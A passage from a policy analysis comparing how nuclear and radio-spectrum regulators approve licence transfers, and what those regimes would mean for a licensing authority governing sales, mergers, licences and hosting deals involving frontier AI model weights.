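Vermont Yankee was a harder case because it had permanently stopped producing electricity in 2014. Entergy had planned to leave the reactor standing for decades while its decommissioning trust, worth roughly half a billion dollars, grew. NorthStar bought the plant for a nominal price and promised to finish most of the work by 2030, using the same trust. If NorthStar underestimated the cost, the trust could run out with the plant half dismantled and no electricity sales to cover the shortfall.

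The state of Vermont asked the NRC for a hearing in June 2017, mainly over whether NorthStar had enough money. Under a settlement in March 2018, NorthStar's parent raised its promised financial support from $125 million to $140 million and gave other financial protections, and the state dropped its request. The NRC approved the transfer that October. Vermont's utility regulator, whose consent the parties also needed, approved it in December.

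Vermont got better terms without having its hearing. Its right to ask for one, together with its separate power over the sale, gave it bargaining power. The dispute does not explain the whole 14-month difference, however. Selling a closed reactor to a demolition company was then fairly new, so the NRC would have had more to examine even if nobody had objected.

### When the buyer is foreign

Until recently the Atomic Energy Act also barred the NRC from issuing a reactor licence to any applicant that it knew, or had reason to believe, was owned, controlled or dominated by a foreign person, company or government. The bar applied to sales because a buyer must qualify to hold the licence. The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* describes the bar as, in practice, a near-total ban on majority foreign ownership.

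A large foreign stake did not always prevent a transfer. In 1999 the NRC approved the sale of Three Mile Island Unit 1 to a joint venture half owned by British Energy, with conditions that kept safety and security decisions under American control. The nuclear industry calls such arrangements negation measures because they are meant to cancel out the foreign owner's influence.

The limits on foreign ownership became clearer in two applications to build new reactors. The French utility EDF and the American company Constellation had planned a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland through a joint venture. Constellation pulled out in 2010, leaving EDF as the sole owner. An NRC licensing board, which hears contested cases, refused the licence in 2012, and the Commission upheld the refusal the next year. In *New Nuclear Regulations Expand Opportunities for Foreign Ownership and Investment*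 (2026), the law firm K&L Gates says the bar on foreign ownership eventually led to the project's cancellation. However, Constellation had pulled out because of the cost of a federal loan guarantee, so the project was already in financial trouble.

At the South Texas Project, Toshiba's American subsidiary owned only about a tenth of the company developing two new reactors. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, the main American investor, NRG, stopped investing, and Toshiba paid for nearly everything. The NRC's staff concluded that this funding gave Toshiba control. A licensing board disagreed in 2014, finding that the measures to negate foreign control left American citizens in charge of safety and security decisions, and the Commission let the ruling stand.

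The two rulings are consistent if the test is who can make the decisions that matter for security. EDF was the sole owner, so nobody else could overrule it. Toshiba had considerable financial leverage, but the company's rules kept it out of those decisions. Such rules may not hold up well when the investor can stop paying at any time. An AI authority would face this problem if a foreign investor with a small stake in Lab A also paid for most of its computing.

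In 2024 Congress relaxed the bar on foreign ownership through section 301 of the ADVANCE Act. The NRC put the change into its regulations with *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026). Buyers from India and 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, may now own an American reactor outright. Turkey is an OECD member but does not qualify, because Congress excluded countries with entities under certain American sanctions on 9 July 2024, and a Turkish defence agency was on the list that day. The NRC received ten comments, judged none significant and adverse, and confirmed in the Federal Register that the rule would take effect on 7 July 2026.

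Even for an owner covered by the list, the NRC must find that the licence would not be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. EDF's sole ownership of Calvert Cliffs 3 would no longer automatically rule out a licence, but the NRC could still refuse one on security grounds. The NRC also says it will keep checking sanctions lists as part of this finding, so a country's position can worsen after 2024 even though the list of exceptions stays the same.

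The new rule is less clear about mixed ownership. For example, a Dutch applicant would be incorporated in a listed country, but a fund from an unlisted country might own most of its shares and so control it. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the rule does not settle how the NRC will treat such structures. The rule also keeps the old bar on foreign ownership for production facilities, such as plants that reprocess spent fuel. Congress was thus more willing to accept foreign owners for reactors than for plants that can separate plutonium.

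### What depends on the reactor staying where it is

A reactor is at a known site and cannot be moved or copied, so inspectors can visit it as easily after a sale as before. Much of the procedure around licence transfers depends on these facts, but the basic rule requiring consent does not, because an authority can examine the buyer of a company, a reactor or a file.

If the NRC refuses a sale, the plant stays where it was, with the same people running it. Refusing the sale of an AI model achieves very little once Company C has the weights. An AI authority would therefore have to give its consent before delivery and control the buyer's pre-purchase checks. Company C's engineers could tour a reactor without gaining the ability to run it, but a trial copy of Model M would already give them what they were paying for. Until the authority decided, they would need to test the model on Lab A's machines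 or over the internet.

The NRC's light review of operations depends on the plant, staff and procedures staying much the same. This approach would fit a share sale in which Company B bought Lab A and left its operations unchanged. But if Lab A sells just the weights, only the model stays the same. The authority might reasonably reuse its earlier tests of what Model M can do, but it would need to examine Company C's data centre, security staff and access controls from the beginning. If Company C intended to fine-tune the model, the earlier tests might be of little use.

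The conforming amendment works because there is one reactor for each licence. At closing the buyer gains the plant and the seller loses it, so the NRC can replace the seller's name on the licence with the buyer's. If an AI authority changed the name on Model M's licence in the same way, Lab A might still have a copy that no licence covered. The authority would have to make Lab A delete its copies and prove it, or license both companies, each under its own conditions.

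Delay also matters more for a frontier model than for a reactor. A reactor can run for 60 years or longer, so a review of five and a half months takes up little of its life. A frontier model may have a successor within months, and a developer that had to wait that long could lose much of the sale price. But a faster review would leave the authority less time to examine the buyer's security, where a mistake would do the most harm. Keeping an approval valid for a year, as an NRC order does, would also be risky, because a security plan that was good enough at the start of the year may not be by the end.

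Decommissioning funds would only partly suit frontier AI models. Deleting Model M would cost almost nothing, but a developer close to failure may have trouble paying to guard it. The authority could make a buyer set aside money, beyond the reach of its other creditors, for perhaps a year of secure storage and a supervised deletion. But the nuclear fund pays for a job whose cost engineers can estimate, while the worst outcome for Model M is a leak, after which no amount of money could recover every copy.

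Deciding who may object to a licence transfer is harder for AI models than for reactors. People who live near a reactor can usually show that a transfer may affect them, and the state where it stands has an obvious interest. Misuse of a model could harm people anywhere. An international agreement would therefore have to name who may object, perhaps the member states, or else let everyone object or no one.

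The foreign-ownership cases also apply less directly to AI models because a model, unlike a reactor, can easily be moved. The arrangement at the South Texas Project only had to keep Toshiba out of certain decisions, since the reactors would have stayed in Texas under American inspection whatever the board decided. A foreign parent of Lab A would need only one employee with the right access to send Model M abroad, and no later ruling on control could undo that. Negation measures for a model would have to include technical limits on who can copy the files, as well as rules on committee membership.

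For a sale of weights alone, the NRC's rules on nuclear material fit better than its rules on reactors, since material can be shipped. Transferring a licence to possess material also requires written consent, and FindLaw's *Inalienability of licenses* shows that the application must cover the new holder's identity, technical and financial qualifications, and decommissioning funds. But a licensee can send material to another company without transferring its licence. Under a separate regulation, 10 CFR 70.42, it may send the material only to someone who is authorised to have it, and must check this first. Applied to Model M, Company C would need its own licence before Lab A sent anything, and Lab A would be at fault if it didn't check. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that an AI authority would lack, because a company that ships ten kilograms of uranium has ten kilograms less, and they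 can weigh what remains, as they also do under international safeguards.

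## How do spectrum regulators decide whether a radio licence may pass to a new owner?

A radio licence gives its holder the right to transmit on certain frequencies in a certain area, usually with protection from interference. Companies often sell these rights without any staff or equipment, so a spectrum sale is more like Lab A's sale of the weights alone than a reactor sale is.

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues radio licences, and section 310(d) of the Communications Act of 1934, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, governs their transfer. Like the nuclear rule, which has almost the same wording, it requires the regulator's consent and covers involuntary transfers and changes of control. But the FCC's test is broader and gives it much more discretion. The NRC must approve a qualified buyer if the transfer is otherwise lawful,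 whereas the FCC must find that the transfer will serve "the public interest, convenience, and necessity".

### What the FCC may consider

The FCC must assess the proposed buyer as if the buyer were applying for the licence, and may not consider whether a different buyer would serve the public better. Congress added this ban in 1952, after the FCC had for some years made the owners of radio stations advertise for rival buyers before selling. Under a similar rule, an AI authority could reject Company C only because of a problem with Company C itself, and not because it would prefer a national laboratory to have Model M.

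The FCC explained how it reviews licence transfers in *Applications of Spectrum Business Trust 2025-1, Space Exploration Technologies Corp., and EchoStar* (2026), an order that let SpaceX acquire licences from EchoStar, a satellite and mobile phone company. The FCC first checks that the deal is lawful and that the buyer meets its requirements for citizenship, character, finances and technical ability. It then looks for harm to the public, especially through reduced competition, and considers whether conditions could prevent it. The companies must also prove that the deal would benefit the public. If the FCC cannot find that the deal serves the public interest, or if an important fact is in dispute, it must send the application to a hearing.

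The FCC doesn't usually re-examine the seller, but its general policy is to block a sale while serious questions about the seller's fitness remain open. Otherwise, a holder facing revocation could sell the licence and keep the money. The Second Thursday doctrine makes an exception for some bankrupt holders. When EchoStar applied to sell other licences to AT&T, T-Mobile invoked the general policy, alleging that EchoStar had misreported how much of its network it had built. FCC officials found that the allegations did not justify a hearing and approved the sale (*Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation*, 2026).

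The same policy would stop Lab A from selling Model M during an investigation into a security breach. It might also leave the weights with a company that had just shown it could not guard them.

### How long consent takes

The FCC's *Assignment of authorization or transfer of control, notification of consummation* (2019), 47 CFR 1.948, sets out the detailed rule for wireless licences. After the FCC announces an application, objectors have 14 days to file a petition against it. Within 21 days of the announcement, staff must approve the application, refuse it or open a further review, which can last 90 days or more. An application is never approved by default because the FCC has failed to act.

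Simple deals go through much faster. The parties certify, among other things, that the deal needs no waiver, that no revocation is pending and that the buyer has no significant overlapping mobile spectrum. The FCC's electronic system then shows consent on the next business day. The FCC relies on these certifications and can reconsider its consent if they turn out to be false.

When a telecommunications carrier reorganises its own companies, such as by moving a licence between two subsidiaries, control of the licence does not change. The FCC calls this a pro forma transfer and usually requires only a filing within 30 days after completion, which is close to a notice rule. This makes sense for spectrum, but if Lab A moved Model M to a subsidiary with its own servers and staff, the security of the weights could change considerably even though control stayed the same.

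Some transfers happen before anyone can ask for permission. If a licence holder dies or becomes legally incapable, someone must notify the FCC promptly and apply within 30 days for consent to transfer the licence to a legally qualified successor. The rule for satellite earth stations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Assignment or transfer of control of station authorization* (2025), counts bankruptcy as an involuntary assignment and allows only 10 days. In broadcasting, the FCC must normally wait 30 days after public notice before it approves a transfer, but the U.S. Code exempts involuntary transfers and those without a substantial change of control from this wait. A month's delay in vetting the successor does little harm at a radio station, but a successor who takes over Model M could copy its files on the first day.

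Once the FCC consents, the parties have 180 days to close the deal, half the time the NRC normally gives. A holder that sells only part of its spectrum must list the frequencies or areas its own licence will no longer cover. The FCC warns that companies may face enforcement action if they close a deal without its consent.

### Legal control and actual control

An indirect transfer depends on who controls the licence holder. Legal (*de jure*) control normally means owning more than half of the voting shares. Under the wireless rule, a move from less than 50% ownership to 50% or more is always a transfer of control. Below that level, the FCC decides case by case, considering how the shares are distributed and how the owners are related, including by family.

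Actual control, or control *de facto*, means running the business whatever the share register shows. The FCC's traditional test comes from a 1963 decision called *Intermountain Microwave*, which asks six questions:

1. Who has unrestricted use of the equipment?
2. Who controls daily operations?
3. Who makes policy decisions, including about filings with the FCC?
4. Who hires, supervises and dismisses staff?
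5. Who pays the bills?
6. Who receives the profits?

No single answer settles the matter. For broadcasters the FCC concentrates on programming, personnel and finances.

The test cost two new companies, Northstar and SNR, about $3.3 billion in small-business discounts that they had claimed after a spectrum auction that ended in 2015. The satellite television company Dish had an 85% stake in each but no formal control. The FCC refused the discounts because it found that Dish controlled both companies in practice, having supplied nearly all their money and secured a large role in running them through its agreements. A federal appeals court accepted that finding in 2017 but ordered the FCC to give the companies a chance to change the agreements. The FCC later refused the discounts again, and the court upheld that decision in 2022. Both companies now belong to EchoStar, which merged with Dish,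 and some of their licences are among those going to SpaceX.

The FCC asks who runs the business in practice, whereas in Toshiba's case the NRC's licensing board asked who could make decisions about safety and security. An AI authority would have to choose between these tests, because an investor might control Lab A's business without having access to the weights.

### Using a licence without buying it

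A company can also rent spectrum. In 2003 the FCC created two main kinds of lease, which differ in who has actual control.

| Arrangement | Legal control of the licence | Actual control of the spectrum | What the FCC requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Buyer | Buyer | Consent first |
| Spectrum manager lease | Holder | Holder | Notice in advance, usually 21 days, or 10 for a lease of a year or less |
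| De facto transfer lease | Holder | Tenant | Consent first |

For spectrum manager leases, the FCC replaced the *Intermountain* questions with a looser test. The tenant may run its own network, but the licence holder must supervise the tenant closely enough to ensure that it follows the rules, and remains directly responsible if it does not. Under a de facto transfer lease, the tenant takes on the main responsibility for following the rules. Under both kinds of lease, the tenant's rights end if the FCC revokes the licence, and FCC rules require the lease to say so.

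By November 2025, AT&T was already using a spectrum manager lease to transmit on some of EchoStar's frequencies, about six months before the FCC approved the sale. The FCC counted this early start in AT&T's favour. If the FCC had refused the sale, AT&T would have had to switch off its transmitters, and EchoStar would have got its spectrum back undamaged.

Company D's intellectual-property licence, which comes with a copy of Model M, is the nearest AI equivalent of a lease. If the model ran only on machines that Lab A could shut down, Lab A could plausibly supervise Company D as a spectrum manager does. But Lab A cannot control a copy on Company D's own machines, so under the FCC's reasoning the deal looks more like a de facto transfer, which needs prior consent.

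### Foreign buyers and Team Telecom

Section 310(a) bars a foreign government or its representative from holding a radio licence. For broadcasters, telephone carriers and some aviation services, section 310(b) also bars foreign individuals, foreign companies and any company in which foreigners own or vote more than a fifth of the shares. If the foreigners own shares in a parent company instead, the threshold is a quarter, and the FCC may refuse the licence only if it finds that refusal would serve the public interest.

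The exception for parent companies matters in practice. In 2001 the FCC allowed Deutsche Telekom, in which the German state had a large stake, to buy the mobile company now called T-Mobile US. An American subsidiary held the licences, and Deutsche Telekom had signed a security agreement with the Justice Department and the FBI.

The FCC relies on other agencies for advice about security. A group called Team Telecom had reviewed foreign investments informally for years before Executive Order 13913 made it a formal committee in April 2020. The Attorney General chairs it, and the Defense and Homeland Security departments are the other members. The FCC generally sends the committee applications to exceed the limits on foreign ownership. The committee has 120 days for a first review and may take another 90 for a second. It can recommend approval, refusal or approval with conditions, such as keeping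 customer records in the United States or letting officials inspect the network. The FCC makes the final decision but gives the committee's security advice great weight.

Team Telecom can also reopen old cases. In October 2021, on the advice of Team Telecom's member agencies and others, the FCC revoked China Telecom's permission to carry calls and data in the United States, where it had operated for almost two decades. China Telecom had to end those services within 60 days.

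The FCC requires a buyer to disclose investors with a stake of 10% or more, but not smaller ones. When SpaceX applied for EchoStar's licences, a group called Frequency Forward argued that China had influence over Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, through the business and loans of his car company, Tesla. SpaceX answered that it had disclosed every investor it was required to, and that none of them was a Chinese citizen. The FCC found no evidence of Chinese control, but the disclosure would not have revealed several Chinese investors with 5% each.

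### EchoStar's sales to AT&T and SpaceX

In August 2025 EchoStar agreed to sell licences to AT&T for about $23 billion, and in September it agreed to sell others to SpaceX for about $17 billion. EchoStar had skipped interest payments that spring and summer and had reportedly considered bankruptcy. The companies applied to the FCC on 18 September, and officials approved both sales almost eight months later, on 12 May 2026. AT&T (2026) announced on 28 July that its purchase had closed. SpaceX's licences go first to a trust set up for its benefit, and SpaceX expects to receive them around 30 November 2027. The FCC waived its 180-day limit to allow this.

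The FCC changed the licence conditions for the new owners. EchoStar's licences required it to build a ground-based mobile network reaching 70% or 75% of the population in each area, depending on the frequencies, and some required 5G. SpaceX wanted to serve phones from satellites instead, and the FCC waived the old requirements and set new ones for signal quality, upload speed and efficient use of the spectrum. By late 2036, for example, SpaceX must provide a strong enough signal 90% of the time across 90% of each licence area. If it misses its interim targets, the final deadline will be up to three years earlier. If it fails the final test for a licence, that licence ends automatically and SpaceX cannot get it back. AT&T also got new deadlines, on stricter terms than it had proposed.

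The FCC rewrote the licence conditions, whereas the NRC's conforming amendment changes little more than the name on the licence. The rewrite let the FCC fit the conditions to SpaceX's technology, but the agency also gave up its earlier aim of a fourth national mobile network. Dish had promised in 2019 to build one, and neither buyer has to. A federal judge has since released Dish from a related commitment to the Justice Department, according to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*. An AI authority that reopened Model M's conditions at each sale could adapt them to Company C's data centre, but Company C could bargain for weaker ones.

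EchoStar's private promises were even less binding on SpaceX. Liberty Latin America had earlier bought some of EchoStar's mobile licences in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. It argued that EchoStar, by selling them, had given up protection from interference for its satellite services there, so SpaceX could not claim that protection either. The FCC replied that any such concession bound only EchoStar and did not "run with the license". The limit would have bound a later owner only if it had been in the FCC's rules or in the satellite licence itself.

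The most unusual condition made EchoStar, the seller, put $2.4 billion into a trust fund for companies that Dish had left unpaid. Dish had hired tower owners and builders to construct the network that its licences required, then stopped paying many of them. It argued that the FCC had forced it to sell the spectrum and that this excused it from the contracts, according to Fierce Network's *FCC gives conditional OK to EchoStar's spectrum sales to AT&T, SpaceX*. The FCC required the fund because the subsidiary that had signed the contracts did not own the licences and was due none of the money from the sales. EchoStar objected that the condition was illegal.

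That subsidiary filed for bankruptcy on 30 June 2026. EchoStar's court papers suggested that an $8.8 billion loan between its own companies might count as a claim on the fund. Such a claim would have used up most or all of the money. On 30 July, the FCC barred claims by EchoStar's affiliates, including any based on that loan, in a second order headed *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026). EchoStar still maintains that its subsidiaries should be able to draw on the money (Neenan, 2026, *EchoStar Says Subsidiaries Should be Able to Draw on FCC Trust*).

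A sale may be both the last time a regulator has much power over the seller and the time when the seller has the most money. An AI authority could use the sale to make Lab A pay for something it might otherwise neglect, such as supervised deletion of its remaining copies of the weights.

### Consent as leverage

A regulator that can block a deal can also demand favours for letting it through. Critics say the FCC did this in 2025, when the film company Skydance bought Paramount, the owner of the CBS television network, for $8 billion. CBS owned more than two dozen local stations, which needed FCC licences even though the network did not. The purchase could not go ahead as planned without the FCC's consent to transfer those licences.

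While the application was pending, President Trump was suing Paramount over CBS's editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election. Paramount agreed in early July 2025 to pay $16 million to settle. On 22 July Skydance promised the FCC that it would have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and that its programming would reflect a range of political views. It also promised to employ an ombudsman for two years to review complaints of bias at CBS. TV Technology's *FCC Approves $8 Billion Skydance-Paramount Merger* reports that the FCC approved the deal two days later by two votes to one, along party lines.

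The dissenter, Commissioner Gomez, accused the FCC of using its power to press Paramount into privately settling a baseless lawsuit (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025). The consumer group Public Knowledge called the merger conditions unprecedented (*FCC Formally Approves Paramount Global/Skydance Media Merger*).

The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that the lawsuit had nothing to do with the review. In the FCC's (2025) announcement, he defended the conditions on their merits, saying that Americans no longer trusted the national news media and that he welcomed Skydance's commitment to change CBS. Part of this argument has a legal basis, because broadcasters use public airwaves and the FCC has long treated diverse viewpoints and local coverage as part of the public interest. But the Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts, and an ombudsman for a network's news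 comes uncomfortably close to supervising its content.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the FCC demanded the settlement. It may not have needed to, because merger agreements expire and a regulator can apply pressure just by waiting. A buyer that volunteered a commitment is also unlikely to challenge it in court after the deal is approved.

The FCC's principle that conditions must relate to the sale should limit such bargaining. In the AT&T case, it refused requests for conditions on phone unlocking and equal treatment of internet traffic because they were unrelated. But this is a weak safeguard, since the FCC itself decides what is related. The NRC's narrower test leaves less room for bargaining. Under a public-interest test, an AI authority could make its consent to the sale of Lab A depend on how Model M answers political questions.

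### What is left when the licence ends

A spectrum right exists only because the state grants it. AT&T was mainly buying from EchoStar the assurance that nobody else would transmit on those frequencies, which only the FCC could give. Without the FCC's consent, AT&T would have paid $23 billion for nothing, so it had every reason to wait. Company C has much less reason to wait for consent to buy Model M, because the weights work just as well without a licence, and they work even if Lab A is running the same model.

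Revoking a licence would be harder to enforce for a model than for a radio transmitter. A transmitter still works after the FCC revokes its owner's licence, as pirate stations show, but its signal can be traced, and whoever gets the frequencies next will complain about the interference. A national phone company could not operate unnoticed for even a day. If an authority revoked the licence for Model M, a company running the model privately in its own data centre would interfere with nobody and might go unnoticed for years.

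Revocation would still hurt a developer that sells access to the public, since its customers, banks and cloud providers could see that it was operating illegally. The threat of revocation is weakest against a buyer that wants Model M for its own secret use, and an authority would have most reason to worry about that buyer. Insolvency weakens the threat even for spectrum, because the Supreme Court held in *NextWave* that the FCC could not cancel a bankrupt company's licences for failing to pay for them.

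## Which AI deals would count as a transfer?

Revoking a licence works poorly against a company that already has the weights, so an AI authority would want to review deals before they close. But AI companies rarely sell a finished model outright. They merge, invest in each other, rent each other's data centres, hire away each other's founders and sign long intellectual-property licences.

The table applies three tests to seven real deals, assuming each developer had held a licence like Lab A's. The tests are direct transfer, legal control (holding most of the votes) and actual control (running the business). No regulator has applied these tests to an AI licence, so the verdicts are inferences by analogy.

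| Deal | Does another company get the weights? | Does legal control change? | Does actual control change? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX buys xAI | Not through the merger itself | New parent, apparently the same controlling person | Little at first | Indirect transfer |
| Microsoft hires Inflection's staff and licenses its technology | Probably | No | No, but almost all the staff leave | Direct transfer if Microsoft got the weights |
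| Google does the same with Character.AI on a smaller scale | Probably | No | No | Direct transfer if Google got the weights |
| Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 | Yes | No | No | Direct transfer |
| Amazon invests in OpenAI | Not by investing | No | No | No transfer, but worth a notice |
| Google's cloud runs OpenAI's services | Google's machines hold them, but Google may not use them | No | No | No transfer if Google cannot read the files |
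| Anthropic lists its shares | No | Yes | No | Indirect transfer on paper |

### A merger that leaves the developer in place

SpaceX acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models, on 2 February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI acquisition means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026). Press accounts describe a reverse triangular merger, and Fortune (2026) reported that xAI became a SpaceX subsidiary. The company that would have held the licence therefore survived, so a rule limited to direct transfers would not have covered the sale.

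It is harder to say whether legal control changed. xAI got a new parent company, but SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats the deal as one between companies under common control, presumably because Elon Musk controlled both. The NRC would probably call this an indirect transfer, as it does when a reactor's owner gets a new holding company. The FCC might treat it as a pro forma change and require only a notice afterwards.

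The NRC's approach suits this case better. Musk was in charge of xAI before and after the merger, but SpaceX brought its own staff, creditors and plans. According to TaxProf Blog, the combined company aims to build data centres in space. If xAI's licence had required it to keep its weights where inspectors could visit, the authority would have wanted to know about that goal before the merger closed.

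### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone, including two co-founders, from Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi. It also paid for a non-exclusive intellectual-property licence and for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection remained a separate company and kept its products. The fullest public account is *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers.

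Microsoft did not buy Inflection or take over its management, so neither legal nor actual control of the company changed. But Microsoft's intellectual-property licence covered everything Inflection owned that was relevant to developing models and chatbots. The detailed list is blacked out in the published decision, so readers cannot confirm from it that Microsoft received the weights. If it did, that would be a direct transfer, because a second legal person gained a copy that it could run by itself.

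The authority would also need to look again at Inflection. Its name and its models had not changed, but it had lost so many people that Microsoft agreed to lend it engineers for a transition period. If the authority had trusted Inflection to guard its weights, that trust would have been based on staff who now worked for Microsoft.

Microsoft argued that it had only hired individuals, who each chose to resign, and that Inflection still controlled its own technology. The CMA replied that a team with shared projects and know-how was worth more than the same people hired separately, and could count as a business even without other assets. That reasoning suits merger control, but a licensing authority has no good reason to stop engineers from changing jobs. It could consider only the copy of the model that Microsoft received and the people who now guard Inflection's own copy.

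In its August 2024 deal with Character.AI, Google hired the two founders and some of the researchers, and got a non-exclusive intellectual-property licence to the company's language models. Most of the staff stayed, so Character.AI kept more of the people who could look after its models than Inflection did, but the deal raises the same question about a second copy. McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, treats the deal as an unusual way of acquiring a company that has since filed for bankruptcy.

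### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has a non-exclusive intellectual-property licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, under terms it announced on 27 April (Microsoft, 2026). It is also OpenAI's main cloud provider and a major shareholder, with a 27% stake according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) examined an earlier version of the partnership under UK merger law, which recognises three levels of control: a controlling interest, the ability to determine a company's policy, and the ability to influence that policy materially. The CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion, yet it could not appoint a director. When OpenAI's board dismissed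 the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft had less than an hour's warning before the public announcement. Microsoft then helped to bring him back by hiring him and offering jobs to his colleagues, but OpenAI's own executives and staff also put pressure on the board.

The April 2026 terms probably weaken Microsoft's influence further, because OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud provider. But Microsoft does not need to control OpenAI to run its models. When the two companies described the previous agreement in October 2025, they listed model weights among the rights Microsoft kept. Of the seven deals, this is the clearest case of a company getting a developer's weights without getting control of the developer, since Microsoft has a long-term right to use copies on its own machines.

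OpenAI releases models often, so fully reviewing Microsoft for each one through 2032 would be tedious. The authority could instead approve Microsoft once as a second holder, with its own conditions, and require a notice whenever Microsoft receives a new model. The authority would need to review Microsoft again if a new model called for stricter security.

### Investors and cloud hosts

In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Its cloud business also became the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI valued itself at $730 billion before that funding round, so Amazon's stake would be only around 6%.

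A stake of that size does not give Amazon control, and investing does not by itself give it the weights. The distribution agreement deserves more attention than the shares, because it may put the models on Amazon's machines and a developer can become dependent on an exclusive partner. The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its control of the computing that OpenAI used. It found no such influence in Google's partnership with Anthropic. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA stressed that Google supplied computing and distributed the models on non-exclusive terms.

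A cloud host may own no shares in the developer. In summer 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft, OpenAI agreed to run services on Google's cloud. Google's machines can only run a model if they have its weights, so a rule based purely on where the weights are would make one of OpenAI's main rivals a new holder. But the hosting deal gives Google neither control of OpenAI nor a right to use the models for itself. If encryption and access limits stop Google's staff from reading the weights, Google is more like a warehouse than a buyer. The authority should still approve the data centre, because the weights could be stolen from it regardless of who owns them.

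### A listing that moved the votes

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its filing created five classes of stock and offered only one to the public, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Seven people, including chief executive Dario Amodei, belong to a company that owns a single special share. That share brings their voting power to 50.1%, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes.

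Under the FCC's rule, crossing 50% always counts as a transfer of control. But the seven are Anthropic's co-founders, who already ran the company, and the weights did not move. Their 50.1% of the votes also does not let them choose most of the directors. A separate trust does that, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trustees are independent and that the company has tried to insulate them from any financial interest in Anthropic. If the authority asked who could make decisions about security, it might conclude that the trust mattered more than the founders' votes.

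A listing should therefore not trigger a review by itself. Outside investors paid more than $100 billion for Anthropic's shares without gaining control. The majority changed because of a single share that nobody could buy. SpaceX estimated in its filing that Musk would have about 82.4% of the votes after its listing, so he would still control the company.

### What merger control and investment screening already catch

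In the United States, companies must report most purchases of shares or assets worth more than about $134 million and then usually wait 30 days. A non-exclusive intellectual-property licence does not count as a purchase. According to the law firm Freshfields' survey *AI Dealmaking in an Era of Industrial Policy* (2026), hiring employees alone generally requires no filing, though authorities in the United States, the EU and China may look more closely if other assets move with the employees. At least nine countries, including Germany and Japan, can require notice of a large stake that does not give the buyer control.

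Reviews can also come too late. The CMA cleared the Inflection deal in September 2024, more than five months after Microsoft announced the hiring. The European Commission also considered that deal a merger, but dropped its case that month after the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. The CMA could not review Microsoft's original influence over OpenAI, from 2019, because the legal deadline had passed. It could only examine whether that influence had since grown into control.

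Even when regulators review a merger promptly, they assess its effect on competition and consider security only incidentally. The CMA cleared the Inflection deal because Pi had few users and competitors did not see it as much of a threat. By that standard, a small company would be easy to buy even if its model were dangerous.

A merger remedy could work against a licence condition. Freshfields reports that when Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought Juniper Networks, the US Justice Department made HPE auction an intellectual-property licence to the source code of one of Juniper's AI products. A similar remedy for Model M would give another company a copy of the model.

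Investment screening comes closer, because it concerns national security. But American screening covers only foreign buyers, and the buyers and partners in the first six deals are all American. The UK's National Security and Investment Act applies to buyers of any nationality. It requires approval before anyone acquires more than 25% of certain AI companies, and lets ministers review purchases of assets, including rights to use software or algorithms. Ministers can impose security conditions on a deal, but they would be judging the risk to the United Kingdom. They would not have to check whether the buyer could keep the promises in an international licence, and they could not amend it.

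### The case for a broad trigger

If a transfer rule had only one trigger, the parties could structure a deal to avoid it. If the rule applied only when a model passed to a different legal person, a buyer could use a reverse triangular merger, as in the xAI deal, because the developer survives as the same legal person. If only a change of legal control counted, the buyer could take the people and the technology without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection. If the rule covered only copying the weights, Company B could buy all of Lab A's shares, leave the files where they were and give its own staff the passwords.

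Companies already plan around merger law in this way. Freshfields advises that careful structuring remains an important tool for managing the risk of a merger review. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid such a review.

The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI could have produced a much larger example. A large majority of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. If they had gone, Microsoft would have had most of the team as well as its existing licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. A rule about changes of control would not have applied, because OpenAI would have remained a separate company under its old board.

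Companies also have ordinary reasons for choosing these structures. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for Inflection's chatbot, users or trademark, because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot. But the authority would not need to prove a motive. Microsoft said it wanted the licence to protect its new employees from a lawsuit, and the weights are just as exposed if that was its only reason.

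### The case for a narrow one

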